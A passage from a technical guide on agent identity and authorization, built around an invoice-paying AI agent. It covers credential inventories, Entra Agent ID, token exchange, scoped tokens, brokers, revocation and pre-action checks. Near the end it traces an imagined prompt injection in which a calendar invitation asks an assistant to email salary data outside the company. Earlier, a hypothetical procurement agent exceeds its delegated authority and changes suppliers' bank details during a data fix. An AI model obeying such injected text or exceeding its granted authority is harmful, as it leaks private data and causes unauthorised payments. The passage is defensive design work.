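The record lists each credential and where the company keeps it, but it shouldn't contain the key itself, because many people need to read the inventory. The recorded version covers the agent's instructions and tools as well as its model, since a change to any of them can change what the agent does.

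The downstream services take the most work to fill in. For each operation that writes or sends something, the owner has to find out which programs act on the result and what those programs trigger in turn. She can stop when a person makes the next decision or the effect leaves the company. Here the chain goes from the drafts table to the nightly run and then to the bank, so an administrator who reads the record can see that the agent can cause payments.

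### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet decided what an agent's record should contain. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked which metadata an agent's identity needs and whether it should be fixed or depend on the task. They also asked whether to tie an identity to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. The invoice agent needs both fixed and changing metadata. Its owner and purpose stay the same across runs, while the clerk's name and the invoice number belong in each run's log.

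The paper proposed that the NCCoE build an example system from commercial products and publish a practice guide. It covers agents inside an organization, where the organization has some control over both the agents and the systems they reach. A supplier's agent that sends invoices to the company would fall outside this first effort.

Two of the standards Booth and colleagues are considering are directly relevant to inventories. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, so a service can verify which program is calling it. SCIM automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. With SCIM, one instruction could remove the invoice agent's accounts from every system that supports the standard, though someone would still have to notice that the agent was no longer needed.

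The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April and drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference session on 10 November. In its August post, which drew on those comments, NIST reported that companies and identity vendors agree that agents need their own identities, and that many vendors are building registries for them. NIST also found that companies commonly run short-lived agents but don't always realize that the credentials should be equally short-lived.

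Some readers of the post thought identity was the easier part of the problem. In a comment below it, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies asked how a system would establish an agent's authority for a particular action after identifying the agent and giving it access. An inventory provides the agent's identity and what its owner approved, but the enforcement point still has to check whether each call is authorized.

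On 27 October, NIST followed the August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the promised sequel on principles for durable agent identity and authorization. The NCCoE's demonstration is still at the planning stage, so a company that wants an inventory this year has to choose its own fields.

### Why agents shouldn't share an account

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose developers have a tight deadline. To keep the integration simple, they reuse a service account that already has broad procurement permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's delegated authority. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. The agent has no named sponsor, and investigators have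 to piece events together from chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

The investigation gets harder when several agents share the account. Suppose the invoice agent, an agent that answers suppliers' questions and another that writes monthly reports all sign in as svc_finance. A draft payment for €4,900 appears with no matching order, and the payment system's log lists svc_finance as its creator. Any of the three agents could have made it, because the account has every permission that any of them needs. Even the reporting agent, which only needs to read data, can create payments.

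The company also can't stop one agent without stopping the others. If it disables svc_finance on the last day of the month, the reports stop too, and somebody in finance will probably argue for leaving the account on. Replacing the key has the same effect until someone gives the new key to the agents that should keep working. To do that safely, the company has to know which agent caused the problem, and it can't tell that from the shared account.

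Surapani and colleagues argue that a person should be able to trace every consequential action to the human behind it, check it against what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. A shared account makes even the tracing difficult, though separate accounts don't guarantee any of the three.

Sharing an account saves work because there is only one account to approve and one key to renew. That may be reasonable for identical copies of one agent doing the same job, if each copy sends a run number that the payment system logs. The company still couldn't use the account to cut off just one copy. Sharing is hard to justify for agents with different jobs.

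Microsoft says that agents in a project on Foundry, its service for building agents, share one identity during development, and that each agent gets its own when someone publishes it. Sharing an identity is convenient for experiments, but if that identity can read real supplier records, so can every experiment in the project.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra ID is Microsoft's identity provider, and Entra Agent ID is the product within it that gives agents their own accounts. Microsoft says that agents previously relied on their tools, each of which had its own identity in the systems it used. Agent ID adds four kinds of object to a company's Entra directory, which Microsoft calls a tenant:

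| Object | What it does | Use at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity blueprint | holds credentials and shared settings; creates and removes agent identities | a template for finance agents |
| Blueprint principal | represents the blueprint in one tenant and appears in its audit logs | the template's entry in the company's directory |
| Agent identity | identifies one agent and carries its permissions | one for the invoice agent, another for the reporting agent |
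| Agent's user account | gives an agent access to systems that accept only users | needed only if one of the agent's systems insists on a user |

This arrangement keeps the agents distinct while offering much of the convenience of a shared account. An administrator can set a policy once on the blueprint, or disable the reporting agent and leave the invoice agent running. Microsoft notes that disabling the blueprint in an emergency prevents all its agent identities from authenticating. But the credentials are also on the blueprint, so a leaked one puts every agent that depends on it at risk.

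Blueprints can also spread permissions too widely. If an administrator marks an application's permissions as inheritable and then grants one to the blueprint principal, every agent identity in the tenant created from that blueprint inherits it. An administrator who wanted only the invoice agent to create drafts could easily give the reporting agent that permission too. If only one agent needs a permission, the administrator should grant it to that agent's own identity.

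Entra separates technical control of an agent from responsibility for its purpose. An owner, usually a developer or IT specialist, manages credentials and settings. A sponsor, usually someone from the business, decides whether the company still needs the agent and what access it should have. A new blueprint or agent identity must have a sponsor, but an owner is optional. An agent's user account can also have a manager, who may request access for it but can't change or delete the agent.

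Requiring a sponsor doesn't guarantee a suitable one. If a user creates an agent through an application and doesn't name a sponsor, Entra normally makes that user the sponsor. The developer who connected the invoice agent could therefore become its sponsor, even though the head of accounts knows far more about payments. An agent can also have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups whose members all have sponsor rights. With that many, each sponsor could assume that somebody else was reviewing the agent.

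Sponsors can disable an agent, but Microsoft's documentation has been inconsistent about whether they can turn it back on. According to Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to that documentation, the current version states that they can't and must ask an owner or administrator. This suits the invoice agent because the head of accounts can stop it as soon as she sees a strange payment, and someone with technical knowledge has to look at it before it starts again.

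Access can also expire, so nobody has to remember to remove it. Entra bundles permissions into access packages, which can have an expiry date. An agent or its sponsor can request a package, and the request goes to the package's approvers. Before the package expires, Entra notifies the sponsor, who may request an extension if company policy allows. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. This is a safer default for permissions than automatic renewal, but an agent that pays invoices could lose access while its sponsor is on holiday, leaving invoices unpaid.

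### What Entra's records leave out

Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* lists details for each agent identity, including its name, description, status, owners, sponsors, granted permissions and sign-in logs. These cover much of the invoice agent's record, but not the workflows the agent may start or the services that act on its output.

The list also leaves out agents without an Agent ID. Microsoft directs companies to a different product, Agent 365, for the full inventory, including agents from other vendors. Some older blueprints may not appear there until someone registers them. According to Entradiff's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, Microsoft planned to close Entra's own registry pages after 1 May 2026 and replace the programming interface behind them, which would require companies to register some agents again. Microsoft's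 explanation of the move, however, says the registration interfaces remain supported. A company that has automated its registrations should check which applies to it.

Even a listed agent may use other credentials for its work. In its list of known issues from the preview, Microsoft said that certain agents built in Copilot Studio, its low-code tool for building agents, used their Agent IDs only for the channels where people talked to them, not for connectors or tools. Microsoft began moving older Copilot Studio agents to Agent IDs automatically in September 2026, according to Entradiff. An inventory should still record the credential behind each tool, because an agent may not use its official identity to access the payment system.

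A similar gap affects Conditional Access, Entra's rules about when an identity may reach a resource. Entradiff records a clarification that rules aimed at an agent identity don't apply when the agent acts on behalf of a user, because Entra then evaluates the user. If the company blocked the invoice agent outside office hours, the rule would cover runs that start from the mailbox under the agent's own identity, but not runs that use a clerk's delegated access. The company would need a separate rule for the clerk.

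Microsoft explains that Entra's audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default. An action by an agent identity appears under a service principal, Entra's general term for a program's account, and an action by an agent's user account appears under a user. An investigator has to look up the object's identifier from the log to find out what it belongs to. Recording that identifier in the inventory beforehand would save time.

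Microsoft also limits some outside platforms to 250 agent identities per blueprint. This wouldn't affect the invoice company, which needs one identity for its agent. But a platform that created a new identity for every invoice could soon reach the limit unless it removed the old ones.

### From registration to a new approval

The company should register an agent before issuing it any credentials, while it can still refuse them. Entra has a setting that lets any user in the tenant create a blueprint. When it is off, only users with a developer or administrator role can create one. Leaving it on encourages people to use the official system, but makes the approval that follows more important.

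Someone other than the agent's builder should give that approval. In Entra, a blueprint lists the permissions its agents need, and an administrator sees them before consenting. The administrator can judge whether "write payments" is broader than necessary, but may not know that the company pays small drafts overnight. The head of accounts should therefore approve the invoice agent's workflow and spending limits, and the security team should approve its credentials.

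Approval applies to the agent in the record, and a later change can make that record wrong:

| Change | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| someone adds or redefines a tool | approve again, even if the tool keeps its name |
| a different model | repeat the permission tests, then approve again |
| a new credential or wider permissions | approve again |
| incoming mail can now start the agent | approve again, because outsiders can now trigger it |
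| the nightly run's limit rises to €10,000 | approve again, because the agent can now cause larger payments |
| a new owner | review the whole record |
| a replacement key with the same permissions | log the change |

Only some changes to the agent's instructions need a new approval. Correcting a supplier's name does not, but removing the instruction to check past payments could lead to duplicate payments. A simple rule would be to approve the instructions again whenever an edit affects a step, a limit or a recipient.

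The change to the nightly run is the easiest to miss, because another team makes it and the agent's account stays the same. Before raising the limit, that team would need to search the inventory for agents that depend on the run. This is another reason to record downstream services in a searchable field rather than in notes.

### Reviews, new owners and removal

Some agents become unnecessary even though they change very little. Microsoft is previewing lifecycle policies that can require someone to reconfirm an agent periodically or require the agent to have a minimum number of sponsors. A separate default policy for inactive agents, also in preview, notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455, according to Entradiff. Administrators have to enable this policy and can name other people to notify.

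Inactivity is a useful but imperfect sign that an agent is no longer needed. An agent that prepares the annual accounts could be idle for eleven months and still be needed, while incoming mail could keep an obsolete agent busy indefinitely. Only someone who knows the purpose of the work can tell whether the agent is still needed, so the owner should have to confirm that it still serves the purpose in its record. The review should also compare the recorded credentials and tools with those in use.

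A spreadsheet of agent owners goes out of date as people leave. When a sponsor leaves, Entra automatically transfers sponsorship to that person's manager, so a human remains accountable, but the manager may never have heard of the agent. In its guidance on managing agents, Microsoft tells administrators to start a new review whenever ownership changes. The new owner of the invoice agent should read its record and either accept responsibility or have the agent disabled. If nobody accepts responsibility, the company should treat the agent as abandoned, because its permissions keep working when nobody is watching it.

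Removing an agent takes more than deleting its name from the list. For the invoice agent, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Stop new mail and clerks' requests from starting runs.
2. Put the agent's unpaid drafts on hold and have a person check them. Otherwise the nightly run may pay them after the agent has gone.
3. Revoke the mail token, database password and messaging token.
4. Disable the accounts, including invoice_agent in the payment database, and remove the agent's tool connections.
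5. Delete the accounts after a waiting period, but keep the record and the logs.

The waiting period gives people time to discover that another program was using one of the accounts. In Entra, deleting an agent identity or its blueprint leaves any associated user account in the tenant. That account can no longer authenticate, but Entra doesn't show it as disabled or deleted, so an administrator has to find it and delete it by hand.

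## Issuing credentials that carry only the needed authority

The payment system allows whatever the credential sent with a request permits. If the head of accounts approves only seven operations for the invoice agent, the company therefore has to issue the agent credentials that permit only those seven.

### Four ways for an agent to sign in

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to handle invoice 2217, and the agent creates a draft for €3,200. The agent could sign in to the payment system in four ways:

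| Arrangement | Name in the payment log | What a thief of the credential gains |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's own login | the clerk | everything she can do, in every system her login opens |
| A shared service account | svc_finance | the combined permissions of all the agents that share it |
| The agent's own identity | the invoice agent | everything the agent may do, for any user |
| The agent's identity plus the clerk's | the invoice agent, acting for the clerk | only what both may do, often at one service for a few minutes |

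The clerk's login also opens her mailbox and personnel file, which have nothing to do with invoices. AWS warns in *Agent identity and permission management* that an agent that assumes a user's role holds all of that user's permissions for the whole session. If several agents share a key, a leak exposes all of them until someone replaces the key everywhere.

An identity of its own shows which agent created the draft, but not who asked for it. This is enough when an incoming email starts the run, because there is no user to name. For the clerk's request, the company needs the fourth arrangement, with a credential that names both the clerk and the agent. *RFC 8693*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the clerk's representative. In impersonation,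 the payment system can't tell the agent from the clerk. Making an impersonation token narrow and brief limits what a thief gains, but the log still can't show whether the clerk or the agent acted, just as if the agent had used the clerk's password.

Microsoft's July 2026 guidance describes investigations that stall despite having logs, because nobody had settled whether the agent was using its own authority or a user's. It recommends logging the agent, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the user it acted for, the time, and an identifier that links the agent's request to the tool call and to the system that carried it out.

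### Proving which program is calling

Before the agent can obtain any token, it has to prove its own identity. A password in a configuration file would do, but anyone who copies the file can then pose as the agent. With workload identity, the machine vouches for the program instead. NIST names SPIFFE, the standard for such identities, among the mechanisms that companies can already use for agents. In SPIRE, a common implementation, it works like this:

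1. An administrator registers the agent's host software under a name such as `spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent`, with facts that identify it, such as its container image and the machines it may run on.
2. When the software starts, it asks a SPIRE service on the same machine for an identity. It presents no password.
3. That service checks the facts with the operating system or the container platform.
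4. If they match, the software receives a short-lived certificate with its name and a private key. SPIRE replaces both before they expire.
5. The payment system checks the certificate's signature and reads the name.

Nobody has to store or copy a long-lived secret. However, the certificate proves only that the approved software is calling, and it doesn't show whether a forged invoice has misled the model.

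### Short lifetimes and a single audience

A token usually carries its own limits, namely the service that should accept it (the audience) and its expiry time. It also identifies its issuer and the party it describes. The issuer signs all of this, so the payment system can detect any alteration. If the audience is the payment system, the mail service should refuse the token.

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A short lifetime helps most when someone finds a leaked token late, for example in a log they read the next day. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents. Short sessions do less against a thief who is already inside the system, because software can create hundreds of drafts in 15 minutes. The company's daily limit on drafts would protect it better in that case.

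Other checks make a stolen credential harder to use. AWS suggests accepting requests only from approved networks and regions, and at approved times. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the host keeps a private key and signs a small statement about each request. The service checks that the signature matches the key named in the token. This stops a thief who copied only the token, but not one who controls the host.

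All these limits depend on the issuer's signing key, because someone who steals that key can write tokens with any limits they like. In September 2026 NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, finalized guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack cited by NIST, in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen commercial signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The guidelines make cloud providers responsible for protecting signing keys and issuing tokens securely. Customers have to configure the services, manage access policies and review permissions. The invoice company can't guard its identity provider's key, but it can have its own services verify every token before acting on it.

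### Exchanging the clerk's token for a narrower one

When the clerk signs in, the agent's host receives a token that describes her. Passing it straight to the payment system would amount to borrowing her login. Under the procedure in *RFC 8693*, the host trades it for a narrower token:

1. The host sends the clerk's token to the authorization server as the subject token, and the agent's own token as the actor token.
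2. It also names the service it wants to call and the scope it wants, here the payment system and `drafts:create`.
3. The server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for this clerk. Her token can include a field, `may_act`, that names the agent as an eligible representative.
4. The server issues a new token for the payment system.

The new token's contents could look like this:

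```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.company.example",
  "aud":   "https://payments.company.example",
  "sub":   "clerk-14",
  "act":   { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "drafts:create",
  "iat":   1796115600,
  "exp":   1796116500
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the clerk, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. The last two numbers are the issue and expiry times in seconds, 15 minutes apart. If the host had left out the actor token, the server could have issued only an impersonation token.

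Jones and colleagues leave many decisions to whoever runs the server, including whether the host has to authenticate itself. The server should require this, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others. The host should also ask for one service at a time. If it requests the scopes `read` and `write` for both the mail service and the payment system, it is asking for both scopes at both services. An agent that only needed to read mail and write drafts could then also write mail.

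Microsoft Entra has a comparable procedure, the on-behalf-of flow. Microsoft says the resulting tokens keep the user's identity and list the agent identity blueprint, the template behind the agent, as the acting party. A company that creates several agents from one blueprint should check that its logs also record the individual agent.

### Where a scope is too coarse

The scope `drafts:create` is narrower than `payments:write`, but it still covers a draft of any amount for any supplier. The company could define a scope such as `drafts:create:3200:supplier-418`, but it would need a new one for almost every invoice.

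*RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines Rich Authorization Requests for this purpose. The host sends a structured description of what it wants to do, in a field called `authorization_details`. For invoice 2217 that could be:

```
[{
  "type":      "payment_draft",
  "actions":   ["create"],
  "locations": ["https://payments.company.example"],
  "amount":    { "currency": "EUR", "value": "3200.00" },
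  "supplier":  "418",
  "order":     "PO-7731"
}]
```

The authorization server must refuse types and fields it doesn't recognize. It attaches the approved details to the token, and the payment system compares them with the draft the agent tries to create. A draft for €4,900 or for another supplier would fail.

| Condition | Ordinary scope | Authorization details |
|---|---|---|
| this amount | no | yes |
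| this supplier | no | yes |
| only after the purchase-order check | no | only if the server confirms the check before issuing the token |
| one draft, not two | no | only if the payment system records that the agent has used the token |

The agent doesn't know the amount when the clerk makes her request, so it needs one token to read and another to create the draft. A trusted program should take the amount and supplier for the second token from the purchase order, not the invoice. Otherwise, the server may issue a narrowly scoped token for a fraudulent draft.

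Companies also need their own rules, for each service, to decide when one request is narrower than another. Lodderstedt and colleagues define no general method of comparison because services differ. In their example, permission to write includes permission to read, but another service may treat the two as separate. A February 2026 proposal, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would at least let a service tell the host which details were missing from a refused request.

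### The current rules of the Model Context Protocol

MCP builds on OAuth. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the version of 28 July, sets out how a host gains access to a protected tool server over the web:

1. The host sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the host where to find its authorization details. It should also list the scopes the request needs.
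2. The host finds the right authorization server and opens the clerk's browser so that she can approve the access. The request has to name the tool server in a field called `resource`.
3. The host trades the resulting one-time code for an access token, naming the tool server again.
4. It attaches the token to every request, and the tool server has to check that the token's intended audience is that server.

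A tool server must not accept tokens meant for other services or pass them on. If the payment tools run on a server in front of the payment system, that server needs a separate token for the payment system, which it can get by token exchange. Otherwise the payment system would have to accept tokens issued for another service, and limiting tokens by audience would give no protection.

These rules don't always apply, because authorization is optional in MCP. Tool servers that run on the same machine as the host and communicate through standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead of using this procedure. On an analyst's laptop, those credentials could include any key she has saved there. Tokens are also bound to an audience only if the authorization server supports it, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) security page.

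Under the protocol, hosts should request only the scopes they need. But if a server refuses a request without listing the required scopes, the host requests every scope the server advertises. That list is supposed to be minimal, so the agent's access depends on how carefully the server's developer wrote it.

Scopes also accumulate. When the agent tries something its token doesn't cover, the server should list the missing scopes, and the host should then request them along with those it requested before. The invoice agent might start with permission to read orders and add `drafts:create` for its first draft. It would still have permission to create drafts when it opens the next attachment. Keeping the scope avoids repeated approvals, but unlike Thomas and Sandhu's permissions, it doesn't switch off after use. The company can avoid this by putting reading and drafting on separate tool servers,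 because each server then needs its own token.

A server may also choose which scopes to require based on a request's arguments. For example, the payment server could require `drafts:large` for any draft over €5,000. This would express a limit without Rich Authorization Requests, but only in broad bands.

### Calculating the agent's effective permissions

Several sets of rules usually apply to one request, and the agent may do only what all of them allow:

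```
effective permissions = role ∩ organisational ceiling ∩ session limits ∩ user's own rights
```

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets. Suppose nobody has yet removed the invoice agent's 33 spare operations. A different clerk, who isn't allowed to look at past payments, asks it to process an invoice:

| Set | What it allows | Operations left |
|---|---|---|
| Role | everything the connected tools expose | 40 |
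| Organisational ceiling | no agent may send mail outside the company, edit bank details or delete records, among other bans | 15 |
| Session limits | the seven operations the task needs | 7 |
| User's own rights | everything this clerk may do, which excludes reading past payments | 6 |

Here each result is a subset of the one before, but the original sets don't have to be nested. This clerk may have 200 rights in other systems, but they add nothing because only rights found in every set take effect. For the same reason, a session policy that listed an eighth operation couldn't grant it if the role or the ceiling left it out.

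Without that operation, the agent can't finish this clerk's invoice, because the company's workflow policy requires a check of past payments before each draft. The refusal is right, since otherwise she could use the agent to read records she isn't allowed to see. To let her work continue, the payment system could offer a narrower operation that returns only whether an order already has a draft or a payment, and the company could allow all clerks to use it.

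When an incoming email starts the run, there is no user, so the formula omits the last set. The agent then has seven operations, one more than when this clerk starts the run. A stranger's email can therefore start a run with more authority than an employee's request can. The company could compensate by setting tighter session limits for these runs, such as a lower maximum for each draft.

In AWS, an administrator would put the broad limits on the agent's role, the task's limits on the session, and the user's limits in signed claims that the service checks. AWS's policy system can calculate the first three sets, but the payment system has to apply the fourth. If the payment system ignores the claim about the clerk, the agent can still perform all seven operations.

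### Exceptions in real cloud systems

AWS has two kinds of ceiling. A permissions boundary caps one role, even if someone later widens the role's own policies, and a service control policy caps every account it covers across an organization. Resources such as storage folders can also have policies of their own, which may add permissions. AWS (2025), in documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, describes how these fit together within one account. In simplified form:

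```
effective = ( O ∩ ( (R ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ G ) ) − D
```

O is the organization-wide ceiling, R the role, B the role's boundary and S the session policy. G is what a resource's own policy grants directly to the session, and D is everything any policy explicitly denies. The symbol ∪ means the sets combine.

Suppose the company keeps bank statements in a storage folder whose policy names the invoice agent's session. Neither the boundary nor the session policy mentions the statements, but the agent can still read them if the organization-wide ceiling allows it. That gives the agent eight operations in a run that starts from the mailbox. If the folder's policy named the role instead of the session, the boundary and the session policy would block the read, and the agent would have seven operations. To be certain the agent can't read the folder, an administrator can explicitly deny it access, because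 a denial overrides every grant.

Forgetting a session policy has a larger effect, because AWS by default adds no further restrictions and the agent would keep 15 operations instead of seven. The company should set up the software that starts each run to stop if the session policy is missing.

AWS also offers a tool that generates policies from records of what an agent has used. Such a policy is only a starting point, because it would still allow tools the agent used but didn't need, such as the command-line tool in the PRISM trials. AWS warns against adding a permission after every access error without asking whether the agent should have made the request.

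Microsoft blocks agents from receiving certain high-risk permissions in Graph, its programming interface for company data. Agents otherwise use the same permission model as other applications.

### Tokens that helper agents can only narrow

If the invoice agent gives a helper its own token, the helper can do everything the agent can. The agent could ask the authorization server for a narrower token each time, but some tokens can also be narrowed without contacting the server. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that does this with tokens called macaroons.

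A macaroon carries a list of restrictions and a code that depends on all of them. Services calculate the code with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short value from which nobody can practically recover the key. Suppose the mail service has a secret key, K, and gives the invoice agent a macaroon for invoice 2217. The agent then narrows it for a helper that reads attachments:

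```
s₀ = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 5521")
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "invoice = 2217")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read attachment")
```

The agent receives s₁ and passes only s₂ to the helper, along with the text of the restrictions. The helper can add another restriction by calculating s₃. It can't remove the one the agent added, because that would require s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. When the helper makes a request, the mail service repeats the calculation from K and compares the result with the value the helper sent. It also checks that the request satisfies every restriction, and it should refuse the request if it doesn't understand one of them.

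The mathematics guarantees only that the helper's token is no broader than the agent's original token. In CAPMAS, a model can help choose the scope, and if that scope is too broad, the codes would still be valid at every step. The agent could also hand over s₁ by mistake, so the host should narrow the token, not the model. Every service that checks these codes needs K and could therefore create new macaroons, so this design works best when one service both issues and checks them.

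Exchanged tokens can record a chain of agents by nesting one `act` field inside another. But under *RFC 8693*, a service may base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current agent, and earlier agents are listed for information. If an agent that browses the web asked the helper to create a draft, the payment system could log that fact but couldn't refuse the draft on that basis. A draft specification submitted to the IETF proposes six ways to preserve a chain across exchanges, some of which would let services verify it and use it in their decisions. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the related problem that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user.

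### Brokers and older applications

The host can attach credentials without showing them to the model, but a credential broker keeps them from the host too. The agent sends a request to the broker, which checks it, adds the credential and forwards it. According to Zhou and Zhang, MiniScope works this way, so the agent never receives a credential it could reuse. In SUDP, which they also describe, a user approves a standard description of one operation. A custodian that holds the credentials then checks the approval and carries out only that operation.

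With a broker, a prompt injection can't make the agent paste the payment key into an email. It can still make the agent ask the broker for a draft, so the broker becomes a confused deputy if it forwards every request. The broker is also a valuable target because it holds the keys for many agents. AWS's gateway for agent tools, for example, runs under a single role that must have all the permissions its tools need. AWS recommends giving that role only those permissions and restricting each tool separately.

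Older applications often need a broker most. Suppose the company's payment system accepted only one key, which could create, change and approve any payment. A short-lived token or a precise authorization request wouldn't help, because the system couldn't read either. The September guidelines offer limited help here as well, since their main scope is signed tokens and assertions. The company could proceed as follows:

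- put the key in a broker and offer the agent only a create_draft operation
- check the clerk's rights in the broker, because the payment system knows nothing about her
- block the network route from the agent to the payment system, so that it can't go around the broker
- record the agent, the clerk and the draft number in the broker's log, because the payment system logs the same key every time
- replace the key, in case somebody already has a copy

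This gives the agent narrow access without rewriting the payment system. But the broad key still exists, and anyone who obtains it can bypass every limit in the broker. If the application allows more than one key, giving the broker its own would at least let the company replace that key without interrupting other programs.

### Renewal during long tasks

A two-hour run with 15-minute tokens needs eight of them. The host can obtain new ones with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to request access tokens. This lets work continue after the clerk has gone home, but a thief who can use the refresh token can also keep obtaining access tokens. Jones and colleagues expect that servers typically won't issue refresh tokens in a token exchange, except where the work has to continue without the user. MCP requires hosts to keep refresh tokens confidential and lets the authorization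 server decide whether to issue them.

Renewal is more useful if the server checks something each time. Before issuing the fourth token, for example, it could confirm that the clerk still works in accounts, that nobody has disabled the agent and that the task is still open. The new token could also carry fewer permissions than the last. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow a host to request fewer permissions than the user originally approved, so an agent that has finished its drafts could continue with only permission to read. A later request could restore the rest, because the user's original approval doesn't change.

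When a task needs unusual access, Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity the same and adding the permission only for that task. The agent then appears under one identity in the logs, and its access returns to normal afterwards. Temporary permissions tend to become permanent if they have no expiry time.

### Revocation

Someone notices a strange draft at 9:05 and disables the invoice agent, whose token is valid until 9:15. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept that token for another ten minutes. The payment system could check the token with the authorization server before creating each draft. Creating drafts would then take slightly longer and would stop whenever the authorization server is down, but both seem acceptable for payments. For reading purchase orders, the company could reasonably wait for the token to expire.

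Token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the clerk's original token doesn't automatically revoke the one the agent uses at the payment system. A company that wants both revoked together has to build that feature or choose a product that has it.

Withdrawing access is also harder when agents share a helper. Suppose both the invoice agent and the reporting agent have delegated access to a helper that reads PDF files. If only the invoice agent's delegation is withdrawn, cutting off the helper completely would also stop the reports. VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, records each delegation as a link and removes only the withdrawn links. The helper keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of valid links remains.

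Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling an agent, replacing its credentials and undoing its actions before they need to. For the invoice agent, the exercise should include putting its unpaid drafts on hold before the nightly run.

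## Checking each action before it runs

The invoice agent's token can limit the agent to drafts for the right supplier without showing whether it has looked at past payments or how much it has already drafted that day. Those facts change between calls, so an enforcement point has to check them on every call, before the payment system acts.

### One decision from proposal to record

Suppose the agent has read invoice 2217 and wants to create the draft:

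1. The model proposes a call to create_draft for supplier 418, order PO-7731 and €3,200. The host holds the call.
2. The enforcement point gathers the facts. The token identifies the clerk and the agent. The payment system supplies the order's amount, any earlier drafts for that order and the day's total so far, €14,700.
3. It evaluates the policy. The amount matches the order, this is the order's first draft, and the new total of €17,900 is under the €20,000 limit.
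4. It allows the call and passes on exactly the arguments it checked.
5. It records the decision and the result.

If the order were for €2,300, the enforcement point would deny the call and return the reason, so the agent could tell the accounts team about the mismatch. If the day's total were already €18,000, the enforcement point would refer the call to a manager.

None of these facts should come from the model, which could report a check it never made. The model shouldn't write the record either. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) have the host's code write it in a store the agent can't change. Each record holds the time, the person responsible, the permission in force, the approval's identifier and how many times the agent has used that approval. It also holds a hash of the previous record, a short value calculated from that record's contents,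 so anyone checking the hashes can detect a deleted or altered entry. Many existing logs hold much less. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed agents' logs through a rule checker and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Nobody could use such a log to prove that a manager approved a draft before the agent created it.

### Where to put the check

The easiest way to set a rule is to write it in the agent's prompt, for example "always ask before deleting." Muruaga argues that this isn't equivalent to an approval gate outside the model, because the model can ignore it. *SudoBench* uses a more careful version in some of its tests. It gives the model a list of granted scopes and tells it to refuse anything outside them, whatever a message claims, but this still relies on the model to refuse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction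 Problem* (2026) makes the same criticism of the rules files that programmers write for coding agents. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of such files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software.

Surapani and colleagues trace an imagined attack to compare the alternatives. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The assistant then proposes to read the salary from the personnel system and then send an email. The right decision is to deny both calls, since the task covers only reading the calendar and the request came from an untrusted invitation. Both reasons hold whether or not the system recognizes the invitation's text as an attack.

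Whether a check can make that decision depends on where it runs. A simple filter beside the model receives the tool's name and arguments, but can't trace them to the invitation unless the framework supplies their source. A wrapper around the email tool can block outside recipients, but can't distinguish this email from one the user wanted. A gateway in front of the mail service receives a valid token and an outside address, so it has to allow all such emails or none. A check in the agent framework can have the full context, including the user's request and the source of each argument, but it does nothing if a helper agent calls the mail service directly.

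Surapani and colleagues conclude that only a check at the receiving service can guarantee a refusal in that last case. The check also requires a suitably narrow token. If the assistant's token covers only the calendar, the mail service will refuse the email however it arrives. If the host uses one broad token for mail and calendar, the mail service has no basis for refusing the email.

| Place | Information available there | What it doesn't cover |
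|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | everything the model reads | a model that ignores or misreads them |
| Agent framework | the task, earlier steps and, if it tracks them, the sources of arguments | calls that helpers or other programs make outside the framework |
| Tool gateway | the tool, its arguments and the token | built-in tools that don't use the gateway; usually, the reason for the call |
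| Operating system or browser | files, programs, network addresses and web requests | permitted operations for the wrong purpose |
| Receiving service | the account, the operation and the current records | the user's request and earlier steps, unless the token carries them |

The invoice company should therefore check drafts in at least two places. The framework can confirm that the agent read the order first, and the payment system can enforce the daily total even if another program creates a draft. If the company has time to add only one check, the payment system is the better place for it, because every draft ends up there.

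### Progent: rules on tool names and arguments

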